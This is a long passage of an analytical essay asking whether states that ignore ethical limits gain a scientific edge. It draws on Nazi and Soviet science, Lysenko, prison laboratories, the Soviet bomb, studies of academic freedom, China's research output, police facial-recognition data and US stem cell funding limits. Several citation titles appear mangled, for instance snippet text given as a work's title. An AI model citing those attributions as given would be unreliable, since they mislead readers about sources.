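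After the war, some of the German physicists suggested that they had not wanted Hitler to have the bomb. British intelligence had secretly recorded them when they heard the news of Hiroshima. On the recordings, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that they had failed because, on principle, they had not wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, answered that he did not believe it. Most historians share Hahn's doubt. If Weizsäcker was right, the scientists' own ethical objections helped keep the bomb from a government that had very few ethical constraints.

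Persecution did more to speed up the Allied bomb than to stop the German one. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of the rare isotope uranium-235, not tonnes. Their memorandum persuaded the British government to take the idea seriously, and British findings later helped persuade the Americans. Moser and colleagues even call émigrés such as Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe the core of the Manhattan Project. If these people had stayed in Germany and worked willingly, they might have corrected the errors about graphite. But Germany would still have needed to build enormous factories while being bombed, and the United States barely finished in time without being bombed.

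The V-2 missile supports this reading. After the same dismissals, the same regime gave its rocket engineers money and priority, and in October 1942 they launched the first successful long-range ballistic missile, which could reach targets about 300 kilometres away. The SS later forced concentration-camp prisoners to build the missiles in underground tunnels, and more people died making the V-2 than in its attacks. Forced labour made mass production possible when German workers were scarce, but the engineers had solved the main design problems before large-scale forced labour began.

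### Lysenko and the loss of Soviet genetics

In the early 1930s the Soviet Union was one of the leading countries in genetics. Nikolai Vavilov had assembled one of the world's largest seed collections in Leningrad, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller moved there to work with him. Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist with little scientific training, rejected their field and denied that genes existed. He claimed that treating seeds or plants, for instance with cold, could alter crops in ways that later generations would inherit.

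Stalin had forced peasants onto collective farms, harvests had collapsed, and the government wanted better crops at once. Plant breeders needed about ten years to develop a new variety, but Lysenko promised to do it in less than three. Musgrave's *Stalin and the Scientists Joseph Ings Review* quotes the book's summary of the period as the story of "how impatient believers turned on the scientific community".

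The secret police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. At a conference in August 1948, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's leadership had approved his views. Officials then dismissed or demoted thousands of biologists, closed laboratories and removed genetics from the curriculum. Lysenko kept his power until Nikita Khrushchev lost office in 1964. Between 1948 and 1964, biologists abroad discovered the structure of DNA and worked out most of the genetic code. Soviet biology was still behind in the 1970s, when its researchers turned to the biological weapons programme for money.

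For genetics, *h* was therefore at least 16 years. No experiment, permitted or forbidden, could have made up for that, because the people able to do the experiments had lost their laboratories. Lysenko used no forbidden methods. The government caused the harm by deciding a scientific question by decree and punishing those who disagreed.

Physics nearly met the same fate. In 1949 officials planned a conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", but cancelled it. According to later accounts, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, warned that the bomb could not be built without these theories.

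### Engineers in prison laboratories

Soviet engineers had been at risk for longer than biologists. Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky* describes the Shakhty trial of the late 1920s, in which the secret police accused 53 specialists of sabotaging industry. The court sentenced 11 to death, and five were shot. In the 1930s, the secret police began putting some prisoners to work in laboratories and design offices inside the prison system. Inmates called such a place a *sharashka*, slang for a shady enterprise. In one of the earliest, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia, imprisoned architects worked on the secret police's Leningrad headquarters.

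Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, ran the most famous sharashka after his arrest in 1937. HistoryNet, reviewing a memoir by his deputy Leonid Kerber, reports that Tupolev headed 150 specialists who designed two successful wartime bombers, the Pe-2 and the Tu-2. The specialists had enough food, decent clothes and cigarettes, but their supervisors knew nothing about aviation, and no prisoner knew when or whether he would go free.

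These aircraft show that coerced engineers can do excellent work, but not that coercion helped. Tupolev designed successful aircraft before his arrest and many more after his release. In the same years, free designers produced the Il-2 attack aircraft and the Yak fighters, which Soviet factories built in larger numbers than the two prison bombers. Because both groups worked for the same government in the same war, comparing them is fairer than comparing countries. The prisoners did have an unusual incentive, since a successful aircraft might get them released.

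The arrests of rocket engineers did more obvious damage. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, worked in the 1930s at a Moscow institute whose patron, Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, was shot in 1937. The police then arrested the institute's director and his deputy, Georgy Langemak, and executed both in January 1938. Langemak's work became the basis of the Katyusha rocket launchers that the Red Army used against Germany. In June 1938 the police arrested Korolev. One charge was that he had destroyed an experimental rocket plane, but the plane was undamaged in the institute's hangar.

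A court sentenced Korolev to ten years, and in August 1939 he reached a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east. He lost half his teeth to scurvy. Of the 600 prisoners there when he arrived, 200 were still alive when he left that December. He left because two famous pilots had petitioned for him and the new head of the secret police, Lavrenty Beria, wanted to seem humane. Tupolev then put him on a list of useful specialists, and from September 1940 Korolev worked in the sharashka on the Tu-2. He later worked in another sharashka on rocket engines to help aircraft take off. The government released him in 1944.

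Any account of the sharashkas that counts only their products understates the damage repression did, since nobody can list what the dead would have built. Korolev's later work is on record only because he survived. The delay that repression caused to Soviet rocketry is hard to measure, because even before the arrests the institute's director favoured solid-fuel artillery rockets over the liquid-fuel missiles that interested Korolev. Some of the lag behind the V-2 therefore came from an ordinary bad decision.

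Forced labour seemed cheap, however, so the police arrested people whose professions they needed, according to research by the historian Asif Siddiqi that David-Fox (2016) summarises in *From Bounded to Juxtapositional*. Geologists, for instance, were "recruited" by arrest for mining projects. The state lost the work these geologists had been doing before, and often lost the geologists themselves.

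Coercion also affected some kinds of research more than others. A false medical finding can stand for years, whereas a test flight exposes a false report about a bomber within minutes. *Medical Research in Stalin's Gulag*, a 2016 article, argues that camp scientists' work had to please their administrators, and that this distorted their science. Allen (2018) reproduced the article's abstract in *Although Gulag science did not apparently possess the lethal character of Nazi*.

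### The Soviet bomb and what spies contributed

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test, despite having lost some 27 million people in the war and jailed many of its best engineers. This is the strongest evidence for premise 3.

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis and worked at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Without it, the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, still sooner than many American officials expected.

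Soviet physicists could not steal the uranium and plutonium, which were the hardest part of the project. They had to find ore, build reactors and separate plutonium on an industrial scale, although uranium that the Red Army seized in Germany helped them start their first reactor sooner. They also had their own bomb design, lighter and more powerful than their copy of the American one, but Beria insisted on the copy first because it was certain to work. They tested their own design in 1951. Espionage mattered much less for the hydrogen bomb, and there they were about three years behind, measured by the first test of a two-stage design in each country (1952 in the United States and 1955 in the Soviet Union).

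The physicists also had unusual protection. Siddiqi (2014), in *Stalin's scientists*, a review of Istvan Hargittai's biographies, reports that work on the bomb often insulated top physicists from persecution, and that they even managed a limited democracy within the Academy of Sciences. Jewish scientists in particular still faced discrimination, but officials were often willing to set their prejudices aside for a project that mattered to national security. Yulii Khariton, who was Jewish, ran the laboratory that designed the bomb.

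The state treated the project's labourers very differently. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* describes how the state used prisoners to build the reactors, factories and closed cities. Hunger and overwork had left the inmates of the older camps unfit for this work, so the authorities set up special camps for atomic construction.

### Sputnik and Soviet mathematics

Korolev's R-7 was the world's first intercontinental missile. Its first launches failed, but it flew its full course in August 1957, and on 4 October it put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. No American missile flew a comparable distance until more than a year later. Soviet engineers had begun after the war by copying the V-2 with help from captured German specialists, but the R-7 was largely their own design. By then Stalin was dead, and Korolev was a free man with a huge budget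 and direct access to Khrushchev.

The Soviet moon rocket of the 1960s was in a less favourable position, and all four of its launches failed. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, lists managerial gridlock, technical limits and shortages among its problems, but says that participants kept returning to a quarrel between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading engine designer. The police had arrested Glushko three months before Korolev, and Korolev wrote from Kolyma that Glushko had slandered him. Their later dispute over fuels was probably more important to the failure than the purges, since the two men had worked together in a sharashka and Glushko's engines powered the R-7.

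Soviet mathematics did well for longer and with less money. Andrei Kolmogorov, who put probability theory on its modern foundations, and Israel Gelfand worked in Moscow through the worst years of repression and trained generations of students. The subject needed little equipment, and party officials could not easily find ideology in a proof. In 1936 the press denounced Nikolai Luzin as an enemy, partly for publishing his best work abroad, but he was not jailed. Afterwards, Soviet mathematicians published mostly at home.

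Isolation therefore didn't stop Soviet mathematicians from doing first-rate work, but it kept much of that work from foreigners for years. When many emigrated after the Soviet collapse, American mathematicians in the same fields began to publish less, according to research by Borjas and Doran that Moser and colleagues discuss. The newcomers were evidently good enough to compete for the same journals and resources. Their departure was also a loss to Russia, as the chemists' departure had been to Germany.

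### Which features depended on lacking ethical limits

Purges and expulsions did the most lasting damage because they removed people whom neither country could quickly replace. Dogma was worse in the fields subjected to it, but Stalin imposed it on genetics and largely spared physics. Isolation did less harm to mathematics than to fields that needed foreign samples, instruments or techniques. The successful projects had generous funding, priority for scarce materials, and leaders who protected their specialists.

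Democracies can supply all of these advantages. The Manhattan Project had them, and so did the Apollo programme, which beat Korolev's successors to the Moon. A government can spend heavily on physicists and let them work without interference while still respecting consent and safety.

The Soviet Union built its bomb faster partly by ignoring ethical limits. Early in 1949 corroded tubes forced the plutonium reactor in the Urals to shut down, and there was too little uranium for a second load of fuel. Managers had workers remove and sort the radioactive fuel by hand for reuse, and many received dangerous doses. This probably saved months. The same plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers drank from. The American plutonium plant at Hanford also contaminated its surroundings, but it exposed people nearby to much less radiation. Observing ethical limits would have delayed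 the Soviet Union, but not by enough to change the outcome of the Cold War.

The purges required a government that could jail its own professors, which is a different kind of lawlessness from letting professors experiment on prisoners. A state could allow such experiments without persecuting its scientists. Japan treated Ishii's doctors very well, and the United States never threatened John Cutler when he infected people in Guatemala. Ignoring research ethics therefore does not automatically lead to the damage seen in Germany and the Soviet Union, although a country without independent courts or newspapers has less to stop it from abusing both research subjects and scientists.

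Premise 3 is false as a general description of these two countries, but it is nearly true of the projects their leaders cared about most. A ruthless government can keep *h* small in one field by protecting the people in it, but it benefits only if it chooses the right field. Stalin protected physics because he wanted the bomb, but he let Lysenko control biology just before it became one of the most important sciences of the century.

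## Authoritarian and free countries compared, and the case of China

Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union are only two cases, and extreme ones. Economists and political scientists have looked for a general pattern across a hundred or more countries over several decades. Their studies estimate how much a country's science suffers when its government controls scholars or does not allow free elections, so they bear mainly on premise 3. The researchers disagree about the effect of democracy, and any general pattern must also be consistent with China, which now produces more scientific research than any other country but has no free elections and little academic freedom.

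### Academic freedom and patents

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. It measures how much a country invents by its patent applications, and how good the inventions are by citations from later patents. Its academic freedom scores come from V-Dem, an institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asked more than 2,000 experts, most of them academics, to rate countries on matters such as how free scholars are to pursue their own research, and combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

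The researchers compared each country with itself over time, after removing changes that affected all countries in the same year. When academic freedom rose by one standard deviation (about a third of the scale), patent applications were 41% higher two years later and citations 29% higher five years later. Controlling for income, population and migration reduced these figures to about 32% and 21%.

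The early data are sparse. Many countries appear in the patent database with no patents for decades, often because nobody had sent in the records, and Audretsch and colleagues counted those years as zero. When they used only the years after 1980, the figure for patents barely changed but the figure for citations fell to 15%. The experts also had to rate universities as they were a century ago. Germany's academic freedom collapsed in the 1930s and recovered after 1945, but so did much else in the country, and a regression can easily misattribute some of the effects of peace and reconstruction to academic freedom.

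The link was strongest in the 25 countries with the most patents and slightly negative in the 82 with the fewest. Perhaps academic freedom does little for invention in countries with few laboratories.

### How an instrument works

A correlation like this can mislead in two ways. A general loosening of political control might raise both academic freedom and patents. Or a government worried about weak innovation might give scholars more freedom, so that patents influence freedom and not the reverse.

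Economists try to get around both problems with an instrumental variable, or instrument. This is something that changes academic freedom but can affect patents in no other way. They estimate how much academic freedom changes with the instrument and how much patents change with it, and then divide:

effect of freedom on patents = (change in patents per unit of the instrument) ÷ (change in freedom per unit of the instrument).

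Suppose a one-point increase in the instrument is associated with half a standard deviation more academic freedom and 20% more patents. The estimated effect of a full standard deviation more academic freedom is then about 40% more patents. Other influences on freedom and patents don't bias this estimate as long as they are unrelated to the instrument.

Audretsch and colleagues tried four instruments, two based on a country's earlier level of democracy and two on its earlier academic freedom. All four produced similar estimates for patents, between 37% and 61%. For citations, the academic freedom instruments produced estimates of about 54%, while the democracy instruments produced estimates of more than 200%. Instruments that isolate the same effect should roughly agree, so democracy was probably affecting citations other than through academic freedom, for example through courts that protect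 property or through trade. Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge this possible problem, at least for patents, and call for studies of countries where academic freedom changed abruptly.

### Whether democracy itself matters

Karl Popper argued that free societies should be better at producing new knowledge because people in them can criticise one another's ideas. Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Does democracy cause innovation?*, using data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in innovation in countries that became democratic with the change in countries that did not. Democracies produced more innovation than autocracies, but they found that democracy itself had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their citations or their originality. Countries that democratised may have been innovative already, or have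 had other advantages.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, reached the opposite conclusion from data on 132 countries between 1980 and 2017. They used a different statistical method and counted trademarks as well as patents. A trademark may protect only a brand name, so the study is weaker evidence about science than it looks.

The findings on academic freedom and democracy can both be true, because elections and academic freedom do not always change together. Universities in a new democracy may remain poor and controlled by ministers. Academic freedom can also decline in a country that still holds elections. Between 2011 and 2021, V-Dem's academic freedom score fell by 0.39 in India and 0.15 in the United States.

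But the two findings do not fit together as well as Audretsch and colleagues suggest. They cite Gao and colleagues to support using democracy as an instrument, on the grounds that it should affect patents only through academic freedom. But if democratisation raises academic freedom, and academic freedom raises patents, Gao and colleagues should have found more patents after countries democratised. They found no such increase. Either the different periods and measures explain the discrepancy, or democracy also reduces patents in some other way that cancels the gain, which would make it an invalid instrument.

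Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, found some evidence of such a cancellation. They looked at American patents granted to inventors from 121 countries between 2000 and 2010, and separated the effect of free information, measured by an index of press freedom, from democracy's other effects. By their estimate, a typical autocracy that became a democracy would gain about 6% more patents from freer information. But in one of their analyses, democracy's other effects were negative overall and several times larger, which made the total slightly negative, though only at the edge of statistical significance. They emphasise the gain from information, but someone who thinks authoritarian governments are better at concentrating resources could point to the negative effect instead.

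### Which subjects dictators damage

Patents cover only part of science. *The politics of academic innovation* (Yang and Liu, 2020) compared 92 countries across all disciplines, using Scopus, a large database of scholarly publications. More democratic countries published more, and their papers received more citations each. Yang and Liu suggest that academic freedom is a crucial cause. This correlation is open to the same doubts as the one between democracy and patents.

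In *Autocrats and the Academy*, Wig, Dahlum and Gjerløw use a larger dataset, covering 13,000 universities and more than 20 million papers published between 1950 and 2020. They argue that dictators must weigh the wealth and weapons that science brings against the danger to the regime from critics sheltered by universities. Repression should therefore fall hardest on politically risky subjects and on places where the opposition is strong, and they found both patterns. Autocracy significantly reduced a country's total scientific output and disproportionately harmed the social sciences and humanities. The papers come from the Web of Science, which covers English-language journals much better than those in other languages, so some autocracies may look less productive than they are.

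Tayebi (2021), in *How Does Democratization Affect the Production of Knowledge?*, found an even sharper divide. In data on 129 countries, democratisation raised citations per paper in the social sciences and business, but had no clear effect in other fields or on international patents. Tayebi used the spread of democracy in the surrounding region as an instrument, assuming that it may encourage democratisation at home but does not directly change what local scientists discover. The sample contained only 38 transitions to democracy, so the study could have missed a modest effect on physics or engineering.

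*Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries*, a seminar paper that uses data on universities and major discoveries since 1900, reports that autocracies direct research into fewer fields and excel in some of them. Stalin's treatment of physics and genetics fits this pattern. A government that wants advanced AI has good reason to leave its computer scientists alone even while it censors its sociologists, so the average loss across all subjects is a poor guide to *h*, the months that a rival in a technology race loses through its own ruthlessness.

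### Academic freedom is not the absence of ethics rules

No study in this literature measures research ethics. V-Dem's five questions cover freedom to research and teach, exchange of findings, university autonomy, campus surveillance, and freedom of expression. They don't cover whether scientists must obtain consent from their subjects or submit experiments to an ethics committee. An expert could even count a strict ethics committee as interference and score the country lower for it.

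Academic freedom has also existed without effective ethical constraints. V-Dem rates academic freedom in the United States as consistently high throughout the twentieth century, including the 40 years of the Tuskegee study. The doctors who withheld treatment in that study were free to choose their question and publish their results. A direct test of ethical constraints would need a record of when each country introduced rules on consent and ethics review, and how its output in the affected fields changed afterwards. Nobody has yet published such a test on this scale. AutoKnow, a European research project in Oslo described by CORDIS, will study how authoritarian rule affects scientists' norms and the novelty of their papers. This is closer to a test of ethical constraints, but it still addresses a different question.

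### China's research output

If authoritarian science were bound to fail, China should be doing badly. Its academic freedom score was below 0.25 in 2021, among the lowest of the leading scientific countries, and had fallen by 0.12 in ten years. The state centrally appoints deans and department heads, and since 2013 every department has been required to have a leader appointed by the Communist Party.

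Its output grew rapidly anyway. The publisher Springer Nature runs the Nature Index, which counts papers in selected respected journals and divides credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Xinhua's *China remains world's top contributor to high-quality research* (2026) reports that China came first again in 2025, ahead of the United States and Germany. According to Nature Asia (2026), China's adjusted total rose 22.4% in a year, compared with 4.2% for the United States.

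China's lead is largest in the physical sciences and engineering. EHangzhou's *China leads latest Nature Index rankings, highlighting growing scientific strength* (2026), published on a Chinese city government's website, credits China with 53% of the chemistry output in the index and the United States with 15%. Chinese institutions took the top 14 places in chemistry and the top 31 in applied sciences. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so Americans produce slightly more per person even in chemistry. But a race between countries depends on total output, so China's larger population is an advantage.

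The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank partly funded by Australia's defence department, tracks research by technology rather than by academic subject. Coughter explains that its researchers take the 10% most cited papers in each technology and count where the authors work. The United States led in 60 of 64 technologies in 2003–07, but China led in 57 of them in 2019–23. University of Utah's *Global Tech Landscape Shifts in ASPI’s 2025 Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) reports that after ASPI extended the list to 74 technologies, China led in 66 and the United States in the other eight. By March 2026, The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2026), on ASPI's own website, was describing China as moving towards a monopoly in most of the major fields.

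Capital Brief's *China dominates in technology research* reports that ASPI sees a high risk of a Chinese monopoly in several technologies, including computer vision and generative AI. A ranking of papers can differ greatly from a ranking of products, however. American companies still build the most capable generative models, but they publish little about how they do it, so citation counts miss much of their work.

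### Citations from home

Scientists everywhere cite their compatriots more than they cite foreigners. A country with many scientists who strongly favor their compatriots will look more influential than it is. In *Paper Tiger?* (2024), Shumin Qiu, Claudia Steinwender and Pierre Azoulay measured this effect by comparing each country's home citations with the number expected from the size of its research output. If a country's scientists write 20% of the papers in a field and ignore nationality when citing, about 20% of their references should be to papers from home. If the actual share is 50%, the extra 30 percentage points are home bias.

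China had the largest home bias of any major country, in almost every field. After Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay adjusted for it, China ranked fourth in the world by citations, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

The adjustment may go too far, because foreigners can also cite Chinese work too little. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (2022), by the same three economists, compared articles by elite chemists and found that American researchers gave articles from China 28% fewer citations than articles from other foreign countries, even after careful controls for quality. If Americans overlook good Chinese papers, some of the apparent home bias is Chinese scientists recognising work that others have missed.

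Home citations can therefore inflate ASPI's rankings, which depend on how often papers are cited. They matter much less for the Nature Index, which counts papers in chosen journals whether or not anyone cites them. A less detailed count in NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* (2026) shows the same shift, with American institutions' share of publications in the top 5% of journals falling from nearly 58% in 1980 to about 24% in the early 2020s. China's exact position is debatable, but it would be hard to argue that its rise is mainly an artifact of citations.

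### What China's success says about constraints

China's record refutes the strong view that a country without academic freedom cannot lead in science. It does not show that repression does no harm, since a country can lead the world and still produce less than it could. Taken literally, the baseline estimate by Audretsch and colleagues implies that China would file roughly 70% more patents if its academic freedom rose by half the scale, to near the level of most Western countries. That figure deserves little confidence, partly because Chinese local governments have long paid people to file patents.

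Money and people explain much of the rise. China spent about 2.7% of its national income on research and development in 2024. Many of its senior scientists trained abroad, and its university researchers publish in English and work with foreign laboratories. Soviet scientists had much less contact with foreign colleagues. China has also, in effect, protected a far wider range of fields than Stalin did.

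A lack of ethical constraints explains much less of China's rise. Experiments in chemistry and materials science rarely have human subjects, so ignoring consent would speed up few of them. Consent rules restrict medical research far more, so a country that ignored them should gain its greatest advantage there. Yet health sciences and social sciences are the two areas of the Nature Index in which the United States still leads. This doesn't prove that ignoring consent is useless, because American medical research also has enormous public funding and a large drug industry behind it. But it is the opposite of the pattern to expect if loose ethics were driving China's rise.

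### Police cameras and facial recognition

Facial recognition is different because the missing limit gave companies training data they could use directly. A program learns to recognise faces from large numbers of images, and a state that films its citizens without their consent has more images than any company could easily collect. A rule that requires consent, or that lets police share footage only for narrow purposes, is a limit on methods.

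In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether Chinese companies benefited from access to police data. When a Chinese police force hires a company to build a facial recognition system, the company often gets access to the force's video. It can then reuse the trained software, and sometimes the data, in products for shops, banks or offices. The economists matched police contracts with the companies that won them and the software those companies later registered with a government ministry. They sorted the software by its likely customers to count commercial products separately from those made for the state.

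Winning a contract also brings money, experience and prestige, which could themselves lead a company to produce more software. To separate the effect of the data, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman compared contracts with police forces that had many surveillance cameras and contracts with forces that had few. Both kinds brought a company money and a government customer, but the first brought much more video. Companies with the data-rich contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than companies with the data-poor ones. They also produced more software for storing and transmitting data, as one would expect of companies that suddenly had a lot of it.

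The police did not award contracts at random, and a force with many cameras might have picked companies that were about to grow anyway. This is less likely because the two groups had followed similar paths before their contracts. A more serious limitation is that the study counts products. A company can register ten slight variations of one program, and the count does not measure whether any of them recognised faces more accurately than a foreign competitor's.

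Andrew Kao joined the three economists for *AI-tocracy* (2023), which examined why the police were buying so much of this technology. They identified 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from news reports, and searched almost three million government contracts. In the quarter after an incident, local authorities bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. The economists tested whether the purchases worked by comparing how strongly weather, which makes protests more or less likely, affected unrest in different places. It had less effect in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. The technology seems to have suppressed protest, although they could not measure this directly.

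The companies gained too. In the two years after winning a government contract, they produced about 49% more software than before and became more likely to export. Competitors without contracts had no detectable losses, so the winners were apparently not just taking business from them. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), the same four economists counted about 200 Chinese export deals for facial recognition, compared with about 130 American ones. Autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy from China.

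These studies are direct evidence for premise 1. Repression created demand for a technology, mass surveillance supplied the data, and the companies involved developed more products for ordinary customers. In this case, a government's ruthlessness raised the output of its own industry, which also counts against the usual objection to premise 3.

These studies provide less evidence about premise 2, since companies elsewhere found other sources of faces. In 2014 Facebook trained a system on about four million photographs uploaded by its users, and the system came close to human accuracy on a standard test. Those users had hardly given meaningful consent either, and the test involved matching clear photographs of celebrities, which is easier than finding a stranger in a crowded street. But in American government tests published in 2019, the most accurate programs for searching large collections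 of faces included programs from NEC, a Japanese company, as well as Chinese ones. Police video gave Chinese companies more products and perhaps an earlier start, but others could build comparable technology without it. None of the studies measures the advantage in months, so *g* is positive here but its size is unknown.

China does place some limits on facial recognition. Since June 2025, companies have had to get consent before using it in many settings and to offer people an alternative. The police have much more freedom, and they are the source of the data that the economists studied.

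### How far the advantage extends

Facial recognition is unusually well suited to this kind of state help because the police and shopkeepers want nearly the same thing from the software, and the state owns far more of the relevant data than anyone else. General-purpose models such as chatbots, by contrast, are trained mainly on public web pages, books and computer code, which developers in many countries can collect. Hours of street video would do little to improve such a model's ability to write programs or prove theorems.

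The history of the Chinese industry supports this. The companies with the most surveillance data did not become China's leading developers of language models, as they should have if that data were a large advantage for general-purpose AI. Among the leaders, DeepSeek grew out of an investment fund, Alibaba began in online shopping, and Moonshot was a new company. SenseTime, one of the main suppliers of facial recognition, also built language models but did not take the lead. Its earlier business still helped the industry indirectly, by attracting investors and training engineers. The founder of MiniMax, another developer of language models, had been a vice president at SenseTime.

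The advantage could reappear where governments hold data that companies cannot get elsewhere. Medical records are the most obvious example, since a state could help developers build better diagnostic software by giving them every patient's history without patients' consent. Private messages might improve a chatbot, and video from streets and factories might help train robots. In each case a free country could get some of the same data by asking permission, paying for it or removing people's names, so the advantage would depend on how much worse or slower those substitutes were.

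## Ethical limits on biology adopted by one country

When one country adopts a limit on a known date and others do not, comparing them is closer to a direct test of the claim than comparing whole political systems. Biology has a few such cases. Economists have studied in detail the limits that the United States placed on federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research from 2001 to 2009.

### The American funding limit

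Embryonic stem cells can multiply indefinitely and turn into any type of cell in the body, so researchers hoped to use them to study diseases and grow replacement tissue. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos a few days old, which many Americans considered killing a human being. Congress had already barred federal money for research that created or destroyed embryos, so Thomson relied on funding from the company Geron.

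Laboratories share these cells as "lines", each grown from a single embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the government would fund research on lines that already existed, but not on any created later. President Obama reversed the policy in March 2009.

This limit on methods was mild because it withheld money and banned nothing. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state funds, but they had to keep that work separate from anything the government paid for. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* describes the burden of raising money and equipping a second laboratory with its own staff. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute in San Diego, told the magazine that he was limiting his effort in the field as a result. Most of the lines eligible for government funding had grown on a layer of mouse cells, and the contamination made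 them less suitable for treating patients.

The policy was generous compared with the past, since the government had never before paid for research on these cells. But the Clinton administration had invited grant applications in 2000, and many scientists had expected more freedom than Bush gave them. Any estimate of how much the limit slowed research therefore depends on what would have happened without it.

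### How far American research fell behind

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated this by counting the later papers that cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, as a measure of how much research built on them. They compared these with 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Americans had pioneered both fields in 1998, but Bush's policy affected only stem cell research.

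Furman and colleagues found that American stem cell research fell short of its expected level by an average of about 40% from 2002 to 2007. The shortfall was 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 they could no longer distinguish American output from the expected level. To see how the shortfall is calculated, suppose that foreign follow-on papers double in both stem cells and RNA interference, and that American papers double in RNA interference. American stem cell papers would then be expected to double too, from 100 to 200. If they rise only to 120, the shortfall is 40%.

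Researchers at the 25 leading American universities made up nearly all their lost ground after 2003, but those at other institutions recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dropped in 2001 and then returned to normal, while papers by Americans alone fell the most.

The annual shortfalls from 2001 to 2007 add up to nearly three years' worth of American output. That would be a large loss, but the figure may be too high. The estimated shortfall was already 51% in 2001, although Bush did not announce the policy until August and a project takes six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues plausibly attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, but that means they did not measure the effect of the policy alone. When they compared research on embryonic stem cells with research on other stem cells, they found a significant American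 decline only in 2002 and 2003. They distrust that comparison because scientists could easily move from one kind to the other.

In *An international gap in human ES cell research*, Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006) made a more direct count by reading the published papers. They identified 132, up to the end of 2004, that had used or created human embryonic stem cells. After 2002, foreign laboratories published significantly more of these than American ones did, and Owen-Smith and McCormick warned that the United States was falling behind. However, they were comparing the United States with all other countries combined. American papers appeared in more influential journals on average, and American institutions were entering the field about as fast as foreign ones.

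Their data also help explain why the limit did not do more damage. Two-thirds of the papers used at least one of Thomson's Wisconsin lines, which the policy allowed, and only 14% used or created lines it excluded. In those first years, most foreign scientists were working with the same cells that Americans could use with federal grants.

Later studies with more data found little lasting loss. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) examined 1,847 papers published up to 2010. The American share was 34%, the same as in RNA interference and slightly higher than in other stem cell research. This study too found that American scientists lagged at first.

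Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell*, looked separately at the creation of new stem cell lines, which Bush had refused to fund. The American share of that work fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–05, while the American share of the whole field rose from 22% to 30%. The percentages for new lines appear to rest on two American papers in the first period and five in the second, so the size of the fall means little, although one would expect a fall in the work that was denied funding.

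Studies disagree partly because they count different papers. A paper that cites Thomson's discovery may not have used his cells, and Moon and Cho note that studies based on such citations tend to find an American decline, while studies of papers that used the cells tend not to. Both methods show an early lag, so it was probably real. It is less certain whether the lag ended for good. *The race is on* reports that American publication slowed relative to that of foreign laboratories between 2008 and 2010. Obama lifted the limit during that period, so the slowdown might reflect damage that took years to appear or the arrival of new competitors.

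### Who replaced the federal money

Private donors acted first. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, which had received about $50 million by 2006. Less famous universities could not raise as much, which fits the uneven recovery that Furman and colleagues found.

State governments eventually spent more than either the donors or the federal government. Vakili and colleagues put state support at $250 million in 2007, while the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, spent $88 million on human embryonic stem cells in the 2008 financial year. Output rose steeply in the states that paid early, such as California, and fell in those that never paid. But New Jersey, the first state to hand out grants, did so only in December 2005, after the national recovery had begun, so state money can explain why the recovery continued but not why it started.

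Foreign partners also helped American researchers. Almost 30% of American papers in the field had a co-author abroad, and Americans strongly favoured partners in countries with permissive rules. The policy may also have strengthened some rivals. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people gave American reluctance as a reason to enter the field.

Countries with stricter rules did much worse than the United States. Vakili and colleagues identified ten, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, where laws or prevailing attitudes constrained the research itself. Together they produced 25% of the papers on RNA interference and 28% of those on other stem cells, but only 11% of those on human embryonic stem cells. The classification is debatable, since Moon and Cho count Japan as permissive, but the gap is too large to depend on one country. It is good evidence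 that a one-sided limit can reduce a country's share of a field's papers to less than half of what would be expected.

### A substitute made from adult cells

The substitute came from Japan, where Shinya Yamanaka's team at Kyoto University reported in August 2006 that adding four genes to ordinary mouse cells made them behave much like embryonic stem cells. In November 2007 his team and Thomson's separately did the same with human cells. Scientists can make these cells, called induced pluripotent stem cells or iPS cells, without destroying an embryo.

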